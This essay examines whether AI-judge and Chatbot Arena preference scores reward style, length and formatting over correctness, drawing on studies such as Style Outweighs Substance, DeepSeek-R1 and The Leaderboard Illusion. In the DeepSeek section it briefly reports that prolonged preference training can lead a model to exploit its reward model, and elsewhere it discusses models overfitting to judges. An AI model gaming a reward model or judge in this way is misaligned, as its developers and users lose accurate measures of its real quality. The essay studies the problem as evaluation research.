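Lambert argues that an answer's style is closely connected to the information it conveys, just as a retelling of familiar history can become a bestseller. He compares two versions of Tülu 3, an open model from his team, answering a question about reinforcement learning from human feedback. The version with preference tuning gives similar information but is much longer and adds numbered points and bold headings. Some readers would find it easier to use. Lambert also accepts that a long answer can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging it quickly.

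Goedecke thinks this second effect dominates. He argues that once models are good enough, most people can't tell which of two answers has better content, so they vote for the longer and friendlier one. Someone trying to fix a program soon finds out whether the answer works, which would explain why many developers preferred Claude Sonnet even when it trailed other models on Arena.

One result from Compar:IA fits his account. In single-turn conversations, responses with one standard deviation more bold text than their rivals had 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% in longer conversations. People may pay less attention to formatting once they have worked with a model for a while. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different needs or have started with harder questions.

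If style sways people's votes away from ability, controlling for style should bring the votes closer to tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this on seven benchmarks with known answers or broad measures of capability. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven, for example from 0.717 to 0.703 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so it is unclear whether style control helped or hurt. The Epoch comparison also left out some of the models whose rank changed most. On the site's live leaderboard, style control lifted one of these, GPT-5.3, from 47th to first and dropped another, Mistral Medium, from second to 28th.

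A regression can't resolve the dispute because good answers are often longer and more heavily formatted for good reasons. A fuller explanation takes more words, and a comparison of five products is easier to read as a list. If a model learns to give fuller explanations, style control attributes part of that improvement to length and removes it from the score. It would remove the same amount if the model had merely learned to pad, because the votes look alike in both cases.

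The features also tend to occur together, so the regression's division of credit between them is somewhat arbitrary. *RSI Arena* adds estimates from human votes on ten models. The table shows the coefficients from three sites in log-odds, where 0.1 means about 10% higher odds of winning.

| | LMSYS | Zilinskas and colleagues | *RSI Arena* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
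| Lists | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Bold text | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Headers | 0.02 | 0.07 | No effect |

The feature with the largest coefficient is different on each site. The sites have different users and models, and they don't all scale or select features in the same way, so the sizes of the coefficients aren't strictly comparable. But if the coefficients measured stable human tastes, they should rank the features in roughly the same order on every site. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating was 0.78 before style control and 0.72 afterwards. Either the better models wrote longer answers, or the correction left most of the effect of length in place.

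A better experiment would show visitors the same content with randomly chosen formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown. If AI judges rated the same pairs, the results would show how much more they reward each feature than people do, and that excess is what counts as overfitting. Length is harder to test this way because it is difficult to make an answer much longer without changing what it says.

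## Judge scores and results on tasks with checkable answers

Experiments on formatting can compare AI judges' preferences with people's, but they can't show whether either prefers correct answers. Researchers can check correctness directly on some tasks, such as solving maths problems, writing programs that pass tests, or keeping a reply under 200 words. In experiments with small open models, tuning that sharply raised judge scores mostly left results on such tasks flat or slightly worse. During the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, judge scores rose sharply and most checkable results rose a little.

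### Three small models before and after DPO

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B with different post-training. The researchers scored each version on Arena-Hard and on SOS-Bench, which they built from 19 existing benchmarks and which has about 152,000 questions with known answers. SOS-Bench gives separate scores for "world knowledge" (which includes reasoning, maths and coding), instruction following and safety.

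The table shows three versions before and after DPO on UltraFeedback, the dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. Tulu, Magpie and UltraChat are the datasets used for supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

| Before, after DPO | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3, 12.4 | 25.5, 24.5 | 43.8, 44.5 | 50.6, 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0, 40.8 | 23.6, 21.8 | 36.6, 38.5 | 43.9, 48.9 |
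| UltraChat | 9.2, 13.8 | 23.2, 21.4 | 41.4, 39.4 | 47.9, 48.5 |

The judge's scores imply gains of about 200 Arena points for Tulu and Magpie and 80 for UltraChat. World-knowledge scores fell in all three, by 1 to 1.8 percentage points. Each of these scores is uncertain by half a point, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the drops. The instruction-following scores are uncertain by about 3.5 points, too much to tell whether DPO helped or hurt.

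However, the error ranges leave out differences between training runs, which can be larger than the falls in score. Two models that different teams fine-tuned on UltraChat scored 18.5 and 14.1 on LiveBench, one of the 19 benchmarks. Results also depend on whether a model puts its answer where the marking program looks for it. When Feuer and colleagues gave a Mistral model its prompts in an unsuitable chat format, its LiveBench average dropped from 14.1 to 3.8. A model might lose a point or two just by becoming chattier, without forgetting anything. The knowledge score also barely measures coding ability, because only 130 of its roughly 22,500 questions are about coding.

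The contrast between Tulu and Magpie is more striking than the effect of DPO. Before DPO, Magpie's Arena-Hard score was four times Tulu's, but Magpie did worse on all three checkable measures and trailed by 7 points on instruction following. A developer choosing by Arena-Hard would have picked Magpie, which might have been reasonable for some purposes, since Arena-Hard consists largely of open-ended technical requests and a model can be better at explaining things than at answering multiple-choice questions.

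Feuer and colleagues also tried other preference methods on the UltraChat model: KTO, ORPO and IPO, which are alternatives to DPO, and R-DPO, which is DPO with a correction for length.

| | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference optimisation | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
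| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |

The five methods rank in opposite orders on Arena-Hard and world knowledge, except for the relative order of KTO and ORPO. A reversal this close would happen by chance about one time in 24. The pattern may only mean that some methods changed the model more than others. ORPO more than doubled the Arena-Hard score with no loss of knowledge, although its safety score dropped by almost 5 points. The paper gives two Arena-Hard scores for the model without preference optimisation, 9.2 and 4.4, so small differences in these tables deserve some caution.

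### DeepSeek-R1

Those models all have 8 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score for a 671-billion-parameter model at four points in its post-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, first fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples. It then applied reinforcement learning to maths, coding and logic problems, using simple rules to check the answers. It produced the next version by fine-tuning on a broader mix that included general writing. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the rule-checked problems with general requests, for which reward models scored the answers.

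| | Small fine-tuning set | Reasoning training | Broader fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
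| IFEval (instruction following) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |

The reasoning stage raised the AIME score by 15 points, while the Arena-Hard score fell by almost 4. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have concluded that this stage did nothing useful. In the final stage, the AlpacaEval score rose by the equivalent of about 250 Arena points. Scores for maths, science and coding improved slightly, instruction following improved more, and general knowledge barely changed. The score on one Chinese test of factual knowledge fell from 66.9 to 63.7.

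So judge scores can rise very sharply without making answers less correct. But DeepSeek kept rewarding correct answers to maths and coding problems throughout the final stage, which probably protected those abilities. It also used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward model. Feuer and colleagues' DPO runs had no such protection.

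### Fine-tuning on Chatbot Arena data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised judge scores by changing the training data. Their broader complaint is that the largest companies receive far more data from Chatbot Arena than everyone else, and they wanted to know how useful that data is. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, for 1,300 steps each time. Data from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own mix of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o compared each model's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

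| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell by 0.6 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena and may reflect overfitting to it.

The MMLU result only weakly supports that conclusion. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, most of which a model picks up in pretraining. Even if the Arena data had taught the model to write much better answers to real requests, its MMLU score would probably have stayed about the same. A fairer test would have people compare answers to new requests from outside Arena.

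Some of the gain may also come from familiar prompts. Arena-Hard's prompts came from Arena visitors, who often ask the same things. In a sample of prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models, removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the total by an average of 20%, and 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. Any gain from familiarity with the prompts is closer to practising on the test than to overfitting to a judge.

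LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment used a static set of 500 prompts, an LLM judge and no human labels, so it doesn't support any claim about gains on Chatbot Arena itself. This is correct, although Arena-Hard's developers had promoted it partly because it agreed closely with Arena rankings. The win rates imply a gain of about 200 Arena points. For Nemotron-70B and Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, the gains in human votes were 8% and 19% of those Arena-Hard implied. At those rates, the Cohere model would gain roughly 15 to 40 points, which is useful but much smaller than the 112% figure suggests. In slides for a conference later in 2025, Singh and colleagues repeated that access to more data "enables overfitting to the Arena", again with only Arena-Hard results as evidence.

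### How heavily judges penalise errors

If judges gave factual errors little weight, training could raise judge scores without making answers more accurate. Feuer and colleagues tested for this by altering the answers of their highest-scoring model, the Magpie version with DPO. In one set, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand. For the other sets, they instructed GPT-4o-mini to make the answers repetitive, very concise or sarcastic without changing the facts. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

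| Change to every answer | Loss of Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One factual error | 13% |
| Much more concise | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A win rate of 40% would therefore fall to about 35% with an error in every answer, and to under 2% with sarcasm. But the two changes to the answers differ greatly in size. In the paper's example, a user asks about building a chatbot that can answer questions from CSV and PDF files. The factual error reverses one line of advice near the end of a long answer. The sarcastic version mocks the user throughout, because GPT-4o-mini was told to be rude and try to annoy the reader. Most people would probably reject the sarcastic version too, and many would miss the error. Feuer and colleagues didn't show the altered answers to people, so we can't tell from the losses whether the judge gives accuracy less weight than people do.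 The losses do show that a small, cheap judge penalizes a model only slightly for an error in every answer.

In the same paper, four judges rated answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Across models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges prioritize style, and describe the high-scoring model's answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite".

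But each judge gave the style rating and the overall verdict in the same reply, so a good general impression could have raised both. The paper's analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments is consistent with this. Style, completeness and correctness all depended about equally on a single underlying factor, so an answer with a high mark for one usually had high marks for the others. The definition of style matters too. The instructions asked for varied sentences and told judges to mark down long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. A judge that followed them should have penalised the formulaic writing that critics associate with tuned models.

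Nobody appears to have repeated these tests with the judges of 2026. In the closest experiment, Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put factual and technical accuracy first when comparing GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini on Arena-Hard v2.0. The 500 prompts are about half coding and half maths. The new instructions moved GPT-4.1 mini's overall score by only half a point, well within the margin of error. They changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts, compared with about 20% when Yorke reran either set of instructions unchanged.

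GPT-4.1 may already give accuracy a lot of weight on technical prompts, so asking for it makes little difference. Or it may often miss the errors, and then no instruction would help. Yorke had no answer key, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The second is a real possibility, given how highly GPT-4.1 rated the small Llama model from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* on these same prompts.

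### When people and judges agree with each other but not with the tests

Poor results on checkable tasks are not, by themselves, evidence that a model has overfit to the judge. People and judges can both prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Both can also prefer a clearer or friendlier answer, and a maths test doesn't measure those qualities. In either case the judge's preference matches people's, and any problem comes from using preference as the goal.

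Feuer and colleagues calculated Pearson correlations between eight leading models' scores on Arena-Hard, Chatbot Arena, and two collections of questions with known answers, LiveBench and Stanford's HELM.

| | Chatbot Arena | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.81 | – |
| HELM | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| LiveBench | 0.65 | 0.51 |

LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. The judge's scores therefore look less closely related to correctness than the voters' scores do, which might seem to count against the judge in particular. But any noisy copy of human preference would show the same thing. Suppose that Arena-Hard scores were simply human preference plus unrelated errors. Their correlation with LiveBench would then be

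0.81 × 0.65 ≈ 0.53

and the observed figure is 0.51. For HELM, the same calculation gives 0.55, and the observed figure is 0.40. That gap is easily small enough to be chance, since with only eight models a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. These data give no good reason to think that the judge departs from people in a direction that leads away from correct answers.

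*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), a larger comparison covering 23 models, also found that Arena-Hard's rankings agree closely with those from human votes, with a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled rankings. Every benchmark tested had a lower correlation than its developers had reported at release. One of the largest drops was for MixEval, which has known answers, so declining agreement with voters isn't unique to AI judges.

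In the model card for Qwen1.5, a family of open models released in 2024, Alibaba originally reported that DPO had improved results in "human preference evaluation" but lowered benchmark scores, and promised a fix. The user JustinLin610 later deleted both sentences. The card included no figures, and it was unclear whether people or AI judges had measured preference. If people did, this is a clear case of tuning that users liked but that made the model worse at something. If AI judges did, it adds little to Feuer and colleagues' results.

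NVIDIA expected a milder version of the same split. It told ID0M that people might prefer Nemotron-70B but that it expected no gains in maths or coding. NVIDIA wasn't trying to improve maths, so a flat maths score would not have been a failure. The evidence that the judge's scores exaggerated the improvement comes from the Arena votes.

Feuer and colleagues report no human ratings of their tuned models, so the same check isn't possible for the Magpie model's rise from 18.0 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard. Human raters might have confirmed most of that gain or almost none of it, and the model's 1.8-point loss in world knowledge is compatible with either result.

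Human votes can also be a weaker measure of quality than judge scores. Suppose tuning makes a model's code more reliable. A judge that works out its own solution before grading notices the difference, but visitors who read both answers for 30 seconds don't. The judge score and the coding score would rise while the votes stayed flat. Someone who saw only the votes and judge scores couldn't distinguish this from overfitting to the judge. Researchers could check for this by collecting votes on prompts with answer keys, then measuring how often people and judges each pick the correct answer over a wrong one.
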